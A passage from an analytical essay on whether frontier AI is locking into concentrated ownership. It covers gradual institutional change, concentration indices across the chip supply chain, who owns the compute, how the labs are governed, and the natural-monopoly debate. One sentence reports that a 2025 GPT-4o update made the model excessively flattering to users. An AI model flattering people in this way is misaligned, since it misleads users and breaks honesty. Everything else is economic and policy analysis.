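The claim that AI is at a critical juncture today cannot pass the whole test, because nobody knows how long the present choices will last. It is easier to check whether alternatives existed. For the environmental provisions of the AI Act, the European Parliament had proposed one. Someone who argues that governments could have kept frontier AI in public hands ten years ago needs comparable evidence, such as a proposal with a budget and a coalition behind it. If, as Kim argues, the companies were in place before the question of governance came up, such evidence may be scarce, and the concentration may have arisen without a critical juncture.

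### Gradual change

Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen argue that small steps can transform institutions, even when no single step looks like a turning point at the time. They reject the view that institutions go through long periods of stability interrupted by brief openings for change. They identify several kinds of gradual change, at least four of which may have counterparts in AI rules.

Layering means adding new rules to old ones that remain in force. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by intended use. During the negotiations, legislators kept this scheme and added separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. These duties are the part of the Act that affects frontier labs most directly.

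Drift occurs when a rule stays the same but its effect changes because circumstances change. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Suppose a model takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and better methods halve the compute needed for the same ability every year. After three years, developers could build an equally capable model with 0.75 × 10²⁵ operations, and the presumption would not apply to it. This example is hypothetical, and the Commission can prevent such drift by changing the threshold or designating individual models.

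Conversion means using an existing rule for a new purpose. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to mobilise industry during the Korean War. In October 2023, President Biden invoked it in his executive order on AI to make companies report to the government on the training and safety testing of their most powerful models.

In displacement, new rules replace old ones. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and three days later issued a new order committing the government to sustaining American dominance in AI. Streeck and Thelen had slower processes in mind, so this example fits only the broader definition Mahoney and Thelen later adopted, which includes abrupt replacement.

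That order's reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months, which counts against the view that AI rules lock in quickly. North's account can explain this. Few organisations had had time to build a business around the duty, and a president can cancel an executive order alone, whereas changing the AI Act requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. How firmly a rule locks in seems to depend on its legal form and on who has adapted to it, as well as on its age.

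Like the other school, North expected change to be mostly incremental. The two schools disagree about how much the small changes add up to, and American land policy can support either side. The framework of private ownership survived throughout, as North would emphasise. But Congress began by selling land and ended by giving it away, so small steps also produced a considerable transformation.

Even if the present structure limits which regimes are available, reformers may not need a dramatic political opening. They can add duties to an existing law or find a new use for an old one. Gradual change can also help incumbents. A company that benefits from drift doesn't have to win a vote as long as nobody updates the rule.

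### Applications to AI

Writers who apply the theory to AI have mostly described how lock-in could happen, and have done much less to establish that it has. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* gives the fullest description of a feedback loop. Finance pays for infrastructure, which makes AI capabilities possible, and those capabilities may raise productivity. Expectations of future productivity then attract more finance. This loop is close to Arthur's adaptive expectations and explains how investment can continue for some time before the returns arrive.

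The paper doesn't measure the strength of the loop. Its equations are shorthand for concepts, and it presents its propositions as ideas for later research to test. The loop could also reverse. The paper predicts financial fragility if productivity stays far below expectations, and an industry that is losing its investors is not locked in, though its data centres might remain after the investors leave. The discussion of Spain and Chile shows that both countries have active AI policies but rely on foreign chips, cloud services and leading models. This establishes that they are dependent now, but showing lock-in would require evidence that switching is becoming more expensive.

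*Why do we need social singularity?* describes "foundational imprints", early technical and governance choices that leave lasting traces in later models, and compares them to the width of railway tracks. Parliament's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between British railway companies, and the Union's victory in the Civil War sped up the adoption of the same gauge in the United States, where railways had used more than twenty. The railway case shows coordination effects, aided by political decisions, because a train cannot run on tracks of the wrong width, but AI models have a less strict need to match one another.

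The paper's evidence on AI is thinner. It cites reports that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions, which is consistent with Chinese content rules. But this would show only that current rules affect current models. An imprint would exist if later models kept refusing after the government dropped the rule. The paper says only that such constraints "may be transmitted" to successors. Distillation is one conceivable route, and researchers could test it by comparing student models with models trained from scratch.

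The same paper describes a scenario in which workers, suppliers and investors who depend on the AI industry form a political bloc to defend it. This is almost exactly North's mechanism, though the paper does not present it as a finding. An opposing bloc of people who have lost their jobs or autonomy to AI is equally plausible, according to the paper, and could prevent the lock-in that the first bloc would favour.

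Schön and colleagues use the term "governance lock-in" for regulation that concentrates on AI's direct environmental effects, such as electricity use. They argue that such rules reinforce the existing model because they give companies little incentive to develop fundamentally different systems. This is a reasonable criticism of narrow rules, but narrow rules are not necessarily locked in. The study lacks evidence that they make broader rules harder to adopt later, as might happen if companies and auditors had invested only in measuring electricity. It relies on a literature review and uses its six expert interviews only as illustrations. It is more convincing about physical lock-in, where data centres and supply chains are costly to replace, and about how a dominant method shapes technical standards and university courses.

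Another argument compares AI governance to the QWERTY keyboard. In this argument, a government in a hurry to regulate AI hires consultants and compliance firms, who gain the experience its own officials would otherwise have gained, so it has to hire them again. This is a believable account of learning effects. Its examples, including Albania's AI "virtual minister", illustrate the worry but don't measure how much the governments depend on outside help or what it would cost them to stop using it.

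QWERTY is also a poor analogy for how this lock-in works. The keyboard persisted mainly because users had to coordinate on one layout, whereas a government that depends on consultants can train its own auditors whether or not other governments do the same. That may be expensive and take a few years.

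## Who owns the labs and the compute

The argument's second premise is that frontier AI starts out concentrated. This is obviously true of some parts of the industry. For example, one company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. But a dozen or so companies sell access to capable language models, and many labs rent their computing power, so it helps to check each layer of the industry separately.

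### The supply chain and the concentration index

Making an AI chip requires a lithography machine, which projects a pattern of circuits onto a disc of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. ASML sells them to a few chip manufacturers. One of these, Taiwan's TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

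TSMC builds these chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia's designs provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's provide most of the rest. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres and rent them out, and labs use them to train models and answer customers' requests.

Economists compare the concentration of markets with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. They square each firm's percentage share and add up the results. If four firms have 35, 30, 20 and 15% of a market, then

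HHI = 35² + 30² + 20² + 15² = 1,225 + 900 + 400 + 225 = 2,750.

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 3.6 here.

The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so the example is well above the threshold. The previous guidelines, from 2010, set the threshold at 2,500. A high index is not itself illegal, but the agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. If the two smaller firms in the example merged, the index would rise by 2 × 20 × 15 = 600, to 3,350, and the presumption would apply.

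Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to the whole supply chain. He collected published market shares as of July 2026 and graded each by how directly it was measured, from official counts to rough proxies. He left small participants out of the sum of squares when a source grouped them together, so his figures are lower bounds.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
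| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
| AI accelerator chips | 86% (one firm) | not calculated |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
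| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises from the models towards the raw inputs. Public debate has focused on the models, which he finds the least concentrated layer. He adds that American antitrust authorities can do little about the most concentrated layers, because these are under foreign or state control.

His data on minerals suggest that people built these bottlenecks and could build alternatives. China refines 79% of the world's cobalt but has 1.3% of the reserves. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, has no ore of its own, so refiners recover it as a by-product of making alumina. Western plants process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it.

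A dominant supplier of a mineral such as gallium can do little harm by raising its price. A higher input price raises the cost of the final product roughly in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up 0.1% of the cost of a chip, tripling its price would add only about 0.2%. But losing the supply could stop production. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, though it later suspended the ban.

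The upstream figures are fairly convincing, but the neat upward slope depends partly on what Akimitsu counts. He treats China as a single seller of gallium but counts individual firms in cloud services. When he also measures frontier models by country, their index for 2026 is 5,539, higher than memory's. That figure rests on only 23 models, but in 2025 China released 48% of frontier models and the United States 41%, which still gives an index of about 4,000.

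The low score for models is the weakest result. It is based on activity on OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, received about 66% of that activity in July 2026. Their share of AI use in general is unlikely to be the same, since OpenAI alone serves around a billion people, most of whom have no reason to use OpenRouter. Akimitsu labels the figure a proxy and also gives a second index, of about 490, based on how many frontier models each organisation released. But his sample contains 164 such models for 2025 alone, so it must include many that were far from the most capable of their time.

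The leading chip designer's share also depends on the definition. It is 86% of accelerators in Akimitsu's data. Stanford HAI, which also counts the chips that Google and Amazon designed mainly for their own data centres, puts Nvidia's share of installed computing power at a little over 60%. Those shares imply a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 7,396 and at least 3,600 respectively, so chip design is highly concentrated under either definition.

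A bottleneck upstream reduces the number of labs only if somebody uses it to decide who gets supplied. ASML has a monopoly, yet several chipmakers buy its machines and compete with one another. Governments use bottlenecks this way when they impose export controls, and suppliers that cannot meet demand do so when they choose which orders to fill first.

### Who holds the computing power

The research organisation Epoch AI uses company accounts, analysts' reports and data on individual data centres to estimate who owns the world's AI chips. It converts different chips into a common unit, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned the equivalent of around 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world total. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned an estimated 71% of the total,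 up from 63% in early 2024.

A repost of a news report on longform.social gives Epoch's figures for the other four as just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, roughly 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. The repost contradicts Epoch on which chips Amazon uses, so it isn't a strong source, but the numbers fit Epoch's percentages. They imply a world total of about 20 million and an HHI of roughly 1,240 for the five companies, similar to a market with eight equal owners. The five companies own most of the compute, but a merger authority would not call ownership highly concentrated because the HHI is well below the 1,800 threshold.

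The imbalance between countries is much greater. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total, less than any one of the leading American cloud companies. That figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024, but even several times that number would not close a gap of many millions. In an earlier count, from May 2025, Epoch found about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters in the United States and 15% in China. That count went by location rather than ownership, so the difference between 15% and 5% doesn't mean that China's share fell by two-thirds.

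Many of the companies that use this hardware do not own it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much of it five frontier labs used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes where they got it.

| Lab | Compute used, in H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
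| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | xAI, now part of SpaceX |

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, a little under a third of the 20 million. Epoch AI estimates that their combined share is probably under half and could become much larger within a few years. The rest of the world's AI compute is used for other work, such as selecting the posts and advertisements people see on Meta's platforms. A well-funded newcomer could therefore use some existing chips, but it would have to outbid their current users.

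If compute use is a reasonable measure of a lab's size, and these five labs are the whole market, their HHI is about 2,200, which is above the official threshold and nearly twice Akimitsu's figure for models. It is probably too high, since it leaves out every Chinese developer and every smaller lab. The true figure for frontier AI presumably lies between Akimitsu's figure and this one, and it depends on how close to the best a model must be to count as a competitor.

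OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic has promised about $895 billion in purchases and leases over the coming years, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Of this, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, which Anthropic can cover with the $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September 2026. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, so it can pay the rest only if it keeps growing or raising money.

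### How long chips and data centres stay useful

Chips lose value much faster than the buildings around them. In their accounts, Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of servers over as much as six years. Meta uses five and a half, and Amazon cut the figure for some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, citing the faster pace of AI development. Some investors, most prominently Michael Burry, argue that two or three years would be more realistic.

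The disagreement is more about when chips stop being worth running than about when they break down. Suppose a new chip does three times as much work as an old one on the same electricity, and the owner of a data centre cannot get more power. The owner may then replace old chips that still work, because the electricity they use could produce three times the output. If power is plentiful and customers are waiting for capacity, the same old chips can earn money for years. Owners can also move older chips from training to less demanding work. An accounting life of six years may therefore be right for one company and wrong for another.

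Buildings and power connections last much longer than chips. Amazon depreciates its buildings over periods of up to 40 years. Grid connections are slow to obtain. Akimitsu reports that a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for permission to connect, up from less than two in 2008. A site that already has power can go through several generations of chips before a competitor's new site gets its first electricity, unless the competitor generates its own.

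Rapid growth reduces the value of today's chips even if they never wear out. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, today's stock would make up 30% of the total after one year and 9% after two. If a company with a quarter of the world's compute stopped buying chips, its share would fall to 7.6% in a year. The capacity added each year is 2.3 times the stock at the start of that year, so AI compute has grown even faster than the contents of Page's never-settling urn.

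The five big owners nevertheless increased their share from 63% to 71% over seven quarters. If the total grew at Stanford HAI's rate, they must have bought about 72% of everything added. They bought most of their chips recently, and would have to keep buying at a similar rate to maintain their share.

### Who controls the labs

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Directors of an ordinary company mainly serve its shareholders, but directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose in its charter. This is a fairly weak constraint by itself, because under Delaware law only shareholders who hold a minimum amount of stock can sue over the balance. The rules on who appoints the directors matter more.

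**OpenAI** began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a profit-making arm in 2019. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. After the restructuring, the foundation held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Later fundraising has probably reduced both percentages, but the foundation's right to choose the board doesn't depend on its stake. A more serious concern is the foundation's independence, since nearly the same people sat on both boards at the time of the restructuring.

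**Anthropic** listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, at $83 a share. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the amount it raised at $81.3 billion, the most of any company on its first sale of shares to the public. The buyers received little say in how the company is run. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of share, three of which determine most decisions:

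- Class A, which the public can buy, has one vote per share.
- Class F is a single share belonging to a company set up by the seven co-founders. It has 50.1% of the votes on most matters.
- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. It elects four of the seven directors.

Anthropic's trust chooses four of the seven board members, and the founders can decide who fills the other three seats. Public shareholders would lose any vote against the founders even if they all voted together. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust has less power than its four seats suggest, because the founders and employees can jointly overrule it. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*,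 if fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' special share disappears.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns all of **Google DeepMind**. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares that carry ten votes each and together have slightly more than half of all votes. **Meta's** AI lab is part of Meta itself, where Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes but a much smaller share of the stock. **xAI** has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX through shares with extra votes. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June. OpenAI had not listed its shares when Anthropic did.

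Among the main Chinese developers, Alibaba and Tencent are listed companies with large businesses outside AI, while ByteDance is private. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund founded by Liang Wenfeng, who leads the lab. Two younger companies, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The Chinese state can influence such companies without owning much of them. In 2021, for instance, a state-backed investor bought 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary and gained the right to name one of its directors.

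Part of Bostrom's proposal for worldwide share ownership has proved easy to carry out. Two of the five American labs became available to ordinary investors within six months of each other, Anthropic in its own right and xAI as part of SpaceX. But listing spreads the income widely while leaving control with a few founders and trustees, so someone in Kenya who buys Anthropic stock gets a claim on its profits and no effective influence over what it builds. Giving shareholders a real say would also require changing the voting rules.

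### Investors, suppliers and competitors

The cloud companies own most of the computing power and also part of the labs that rent it. In a January 2025 report, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, examined Microsoft's early partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The investors had obtained stakes, shares of revenue, some exclusive rights, and rights to be consulted. The labs had agreed to spend much of the money they received on the investors' cloud services. The staff worried that such deals could make it harder for other developers to obtain computing power, make it expensive for a lab to change supplier, and give the cloud companies access to confidential information about their partners.

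The exclusive terms have since loosened, at least for OpenAI. Microsoft became OpenAI's only cloud provider in 2019. In January 2025 Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity in place of exclusivity, which it then gave up in the October restructuring. At the same time, OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

Anthropic's contracts also require minimum purchases. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, however much capacity it uses. Anthropic can still buy elsewhere, and it also rents from SpaceX, which owns a rival lab. But because it must pay for the Google and Amazon capacity anyway, it has a strong reason to use that capacity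 first. Both contracts will probably outlast most of the chips that Google and Amazon are installing today.

Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic at the listing, and Google owned 13.4%. Amazon also holds notes it could exchange for more shares, which would raise its stake to 23.6%, but a contractual cap that it chose not to waive prevents this for now. Google's stake is capped at 14.99%, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Neither company can vote its shares.

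The standard HHI ignores such stakes and would treat Google and Anthropic as fully separate. The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop worked out a correction for partial ownership. If one competitor owns a fraction of another but has no control over it, the index rises by that fraction multiplied by the two market shares. Using compute as the measure of size, Google DeepMind has 25.8% of the five-lab total and Anthropic 19.4%, so

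increase = 0.134 × 25.8 × 19.4 ≈ 67.

A full merger of the two would add about 1,000. The correction is small because a company with 13% of a rival's profits still gains far more by winning a customer itself than when the rival wins that customer.

This calculation covers only the shares, but the commercial ties are probably more important. Between January and September 2026, Anthropic earned about 44% of its revenue by selling its model, Claude, through the cloud companies' marketplaces, compared with 11% in 2023. The cloud companies keep a fee on these sales and can see Anthropic's prices there, while selling competing models to many of the same customers. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers might put their own computing needs first, or those of competitors in which they have invested. In a shortage, a supplier could therefore limit a lab's access to computing power without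 using its votes as a shareholder.

Google and Amazon would have a good deal to lose if they denied Anthropic computing capacity to help their own labs. At the listing price, their stakes in Anthropic were worth about $308 billion. Anthropic must also pay Google at least about $16.5 billion a year, so two years of payments would equal the roughly $33 billion Google has invested. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC inquiry when she chaired the agency, said at the time of the listing that the stakes had created the deep conflicts of interest that regulators had feared. She may be right, but evidence that a cloud company had denied a partner capacity to help its own lab would be a much stronger reason for concern.

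Other suppliers have now bought shares too. Alongside the public sale, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately, about $10 billion of them to Google. The other buyers were Microsoft, the chip designers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, the memory maker Micron, and TSMC.

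## Whether the leaders' advantages grow or erode

The argument's third premise is that the leaders' advantages reinforce themselves. If they don't, rivals may reduce the present concentration without help from governments. Most of the dispute so far has been about the market for models, and whether one firm could eventually serve everybody more cheaply than several could.

### The case for a natural monopoly

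The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning has the makings of a natural monopoly, and he and Ganesh Sitaraman later proposed a programme of regulation based on that view. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra also found economies of scale that could concentrate the market for large AI models, though they described competition at the time as fierce. The basic claims are that a model costs a great deal to train and very little to use, that users of popular models supply data that improve those models, and that the leading firms can raise more money than their rivals for the next round of training.

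The formal test for a natural monopoly is whether costs are subadditive. This means that one firm can produce a given total more cheaply than two firms that divide it between them:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and answering all customers' requests for a year costs $5 billion. One lab can serve everyone for $6 billion. If two labs split the customers evenly, each must train its own model, so together they spend 2 × ($1 billion + $2.5 billion) = $7 billion. Competition adds $1 billion, or 17%, to the total.

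Competition between the two labs may not last. If customers see their models as interchangeable, each lab gains by undercutting the other until the price barely covers the cost of answering requests. Neither lab then recovers its $1 billion investment. An investor who foresees this will not fund the second lab.

The argument from data is about quality rather than cost. Narechania pointed out that the first company in a market can learn from real customers before any competitor does. A better product attracts more customers, who supply more data. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models this loop mathematically, assuming that data lose value with age. In the model, if labs learn from new data fast enough relative to how quickly old data go stale, an evenly divided market becomes unstable and one firm takes everything, even without predatory pricing or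 barriers to entry. Below that threshold, several firms can coexist.

A leader in this model must keep improving, because customers judge each lab against the best alternative, so every improvement by a rival lowers the value of what the leader has already built. Zhang and Zhang's simulation reproduces both effects, but it contains the same mechanisms as the theory, so we cannot use it to determine which side of the threshold the real industry is on.

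### The reply from Goldstein and Salib

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the theory fits the industry badly. In 2017 Google had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it had far more money and computing power than any start-up. It was the obvious candidate for a monopoly, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. By Goldstein and Salib's count, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all had a plausible claim to the world's best model within the past two or three years. GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out within four months of one another in 2025.

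Prices fell too. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens, or pieces of text, for its o3 model and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 later the same year. A firm without competitors would be unlikely to cut prices this much. It is less clear whether the price cuts are evidence against concentration, since the same four companies keep appearing at the top, although xAI only started in 2023.

On cost, Goldstein and Salib mainly argue that training is cheap relative to the market. They estimate that OpenAI could unlock more than $10 billion of revenue with roughly $1 billion of training and $5 billion of computing for users. In the two-lab example, if the number of customers grew tenfold and training still cost $1 billion, one lab would spend $51 billion and two would spend $52 billion between them. The waste from training twice would fall from 17% to 2%, so hardly anyone would call the market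 a natural monopoly.

But training costs don't stay fixed. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton argued that when firms can improve a product by spending more upfront, a larger market leads them to spend more, so it doesn't necessarily have room for more firms. If training costs rose to $10 billion as the number of customers grew tenfold, one lab would spend $60 billion and two would spend $70 billion, and the waste would be back at 17%.

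The final training run is also less than half of what a lab must spend before it has anything to sell. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, with less than half going to the final runs of released models, and about $2 billion on serving users. If a second lab had to spend the same $5 billion to compete for the same users, the industry's total spending would rise from $7 billion to $12 billion. This probably overstates the waste, since two labs rarely run the same experiments, but fixed costs still look much more important than Goldstein and Salib suggest.

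Goldstein and Salib respond to the argument from data that the leading labs no longer improve their models mainly by training them on more human text. The labs increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a hard problem whose answer a computer can check. Training software then adjusts the model's weights to make the successful chains of reasoning more likely. This requires many good problems and virtual environments, but Goldstein and Salib consider user data close to irrelevant. Too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when an update to GPT-4o made it excessively flattering.

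*Contested Ground* (2025), a paper from the economics consultancy Charles River Associates, likewise finds that generative AI largely lacks the data feedback loops of search and social media. The firm advises companies in competition cases, which is a reason for some caution, but two quite different analyses agree on this point.

The user-data loop could return in another form. Goldstein and Salib imagine an AI system that learns an electrician's job by watching through a camera and directing a human's hands. They doubt that this would make the volume of user data decisive, though they can't rule it out. Virtual environments cost money to build, and a lab with more revenue can buy more of them. Wealth may therefore remain an advantage even though the shift to reinforcement learning makes having many users less valuable.

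If frontier AI firms did have a little market power, Goldstein and Salib would welcome it. They draw on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for work on innovation and growth. A firm has little reason to fund an invention if it expects competitors to copy it at once. But without any competitors, it has little reason to improve. Patents address the first problem by granting a temporary monopoly. Goldstein and Salib think frontier AI may already have something similar, with about four firms earning extra profits for a few months until cheaper models catch up. They advise governments worried about monopoly to do nothing for now. They particularly oppose regulating a lab like a utility, with officials setting prices and quality standards, because even the leading researchers disagree about which technical approaches will succeed.

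This may be right about innovation, but much of what the third premise needs would still hold if the lead only passed among the same four firms. Goldstein and Salib even sketch a future without monopoly in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year by 2045, at profit margins of 1%, and together automate about 6% of the world economy. They describe these companies as immensely powerful. Such a market could reasonably count as competitive to an economist and concentrated to a political scientist.

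They also analyse only the market for general-purpose models, not the markets for chips or cloud computing. They accept that those two markets look substantially more concentrated, and take no position on how either will develop.

### What it costs to follow

Whether the leaders' advantages grow or erode depends largely on whether followers can catch up cheaply. One reason Goldstein and Salib give to expect this to continue is that better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability, by about half every eight months according to researchers at Epoch AI.

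The second is that ability rises slowly with computing power. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error fell as computing power C grew, in proportion to C⁻⁰·⁰⁵. A lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power would then have an error only about 12% larger (10⁰·⁰⁵ ≈ 1.12). But that difference may matter a great deal to customers. Zhang and Zhang assume that a model's economic value grows more than proportionally with the computing and data that go into it, even though its technical scores improve ever more slowly.

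The best-known example is V3, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek released in December 2024. V3 clearly outperformed GPT-4, which was then 21 months old, and its final training run cost a little over $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. At the general trend of halving every eight months, a cost of $100 million would have fallen to about $16 million in that time, so the trend explains most of the saving, though DeepSeek did better still. The $5 million excludes the cost of earlier research. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure excludes such costs too, and that anyone can now use DeepSeek's published methods.

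The harder task is to stay close behind a moving leader. Goldstein and Salib cite another Epoch AI estimate, from 2024, that the cost of the largest training runs was doubling every eight months. Putting the two trends together gives a rough price for following. A lab that is eight months behind needs to match a model that cost half as much as the leader's current one, and better methods have halved that cost again. In general,

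follower's cost ÷ leader's current cost = 2^(−lag in months ÷ 4).

| Months behind | Share of the leader's current training cost | Cost if the leader spends $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | $500 million |
| 6 | 35% | $350 million |
| 12 | 12.5% | $125 million |
| 24 | 1.6% | $16 million |

On these trends, being two years behind is very cheap, but being six months behind, the lag Goldstein and Salib have in mind, is not especially cheap. A follower's costs also double every eight months if it keeps the same distance. Distillation can reduce these costs further. The table's accuracy depends on the two trend estimates, and the estimate of rising costs is more than two years old.

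In practice, the followers have kept up well. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones, and its estimate for 2026 is about four months. This is probably the best single piece of evidence against a runaway lead in models. But the comparison relies on published tests, which developers can tune their models for, and it misses any stronger models that labs use internally but have not released.

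A four-month lag also matters more when progress is fast. If the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete doubled every year, a follower four months behind could complete tasks about 79% as long as the leader's. If it doubled every four months, the figure would be 50%. Many customers evidently think the difference is worth paying for, since Anthropic takes in tens of billions of dollars a year while capable models are free to download.

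### Switching costs in business software

If followers keep copying the leaders within months, the labs have to find some other way to make money. In *Up the Stack* (July 2026), Narayanan and Kapur start from the same price competition that worries a second lab's investors. In what economists call the Bertrand paradox, firms that sell identical products undercut one another until the price equals the cost of making one more unit. Narayanan and Kapur think AI models meet the conditions for this unusually well. At least three labs make similar models at similar cost, they can all serve the whole world, and routing tools let developers switch between them easily.

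The labs could not make up for thin margins by selling more. Narayanan and Kapur cite estimates that companies will invest $4–8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To recover $4 trillion over five years at a net margin of 5%, the industry would need $16 trillion in revenue a year (4 ÷ 5 ÷ 0.05). To recover $8 trillion, it would need $32 trillion a year, about a quarter of today's world economy.

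They also looked at six older industries that needed heavy investment. Railways, electricity, telecoms and airlines created enormous value for their customers but kept little of it. Airlines, for example, typically earn net margins of 2–4%. The exceptions were cloud computing, where switching providers was expensive, and chip manufacturing, where TSMC came close to a monopoly. But their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar thinks regulation, rather than competition, kept the profits of railways and utilities down. If he is right, lightly regulated AI companies might be more profitable than these precedents suggest.

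Narayanan and Kapur expect the labs to escape price competition by selling products that are harder to replace than models. An AI system inside a company accumulates documents, a memory of past work, and custom procedures. Suppose the company pays $1 million a year for it, and moving everything to an equally good competitor would cost $600,000. If the company plans three years ahead, its supplier can charge up to $200,000 a year more than the competitor before switching saves money. The supplier therefore has pricing power even if the underlying models are identical.

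The extreme case would be a "digital worker" that serves every team and holds knowledge about the organisation that nobody has written down. Narayanan and Kapur see Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, as perhaps the first such product from a major lab. They warn that a company might be effectively unable to replace such a product without a way to transfer what it has learned.

Narayanan and Kapur also describe other sources of lock-in. Employees may lose the ability to work without the system, or get used to one supplier's way of doing things. Some users become attached to a model's personality, and protests persuaded OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o after withdrawing it. Long contracts and prepaid credits also keep customers with a supplier. Customer data could become valuable again if businesses let labs train on records of how agents carry out their work. Most have refused so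 far, but they note that one willing customer in each sector might be enough to start the loop.

All of this is a forecast. OpenAI's attempt at an app store for customised versions of ChatGPT failed to create much of an ecosystem, and Claude's equivalent is still small. Much of the data that would make it hard for customers to switch is in older business systems such as Salesforce and SAP, which the labs do not control. Before signing, large customers can demand the right to take their data elsewhere. *Contested Ground* finds that they typically use several AI providers at once, probably because their experience with earlier software made them fear lock-in.

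Goldstein and Salib see differences between products as a further protection against monopoly, since a customer who likes Claude for programming and ChatGPT for mathematics may pay for both. Narayanan and Kapur would agree that this keeps several firms in business. But those differences also let each firm raise its price and make it harder for a newcomer to win customers with a model that is only as good as the existing ones.

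### RAND's model of a runaway lead

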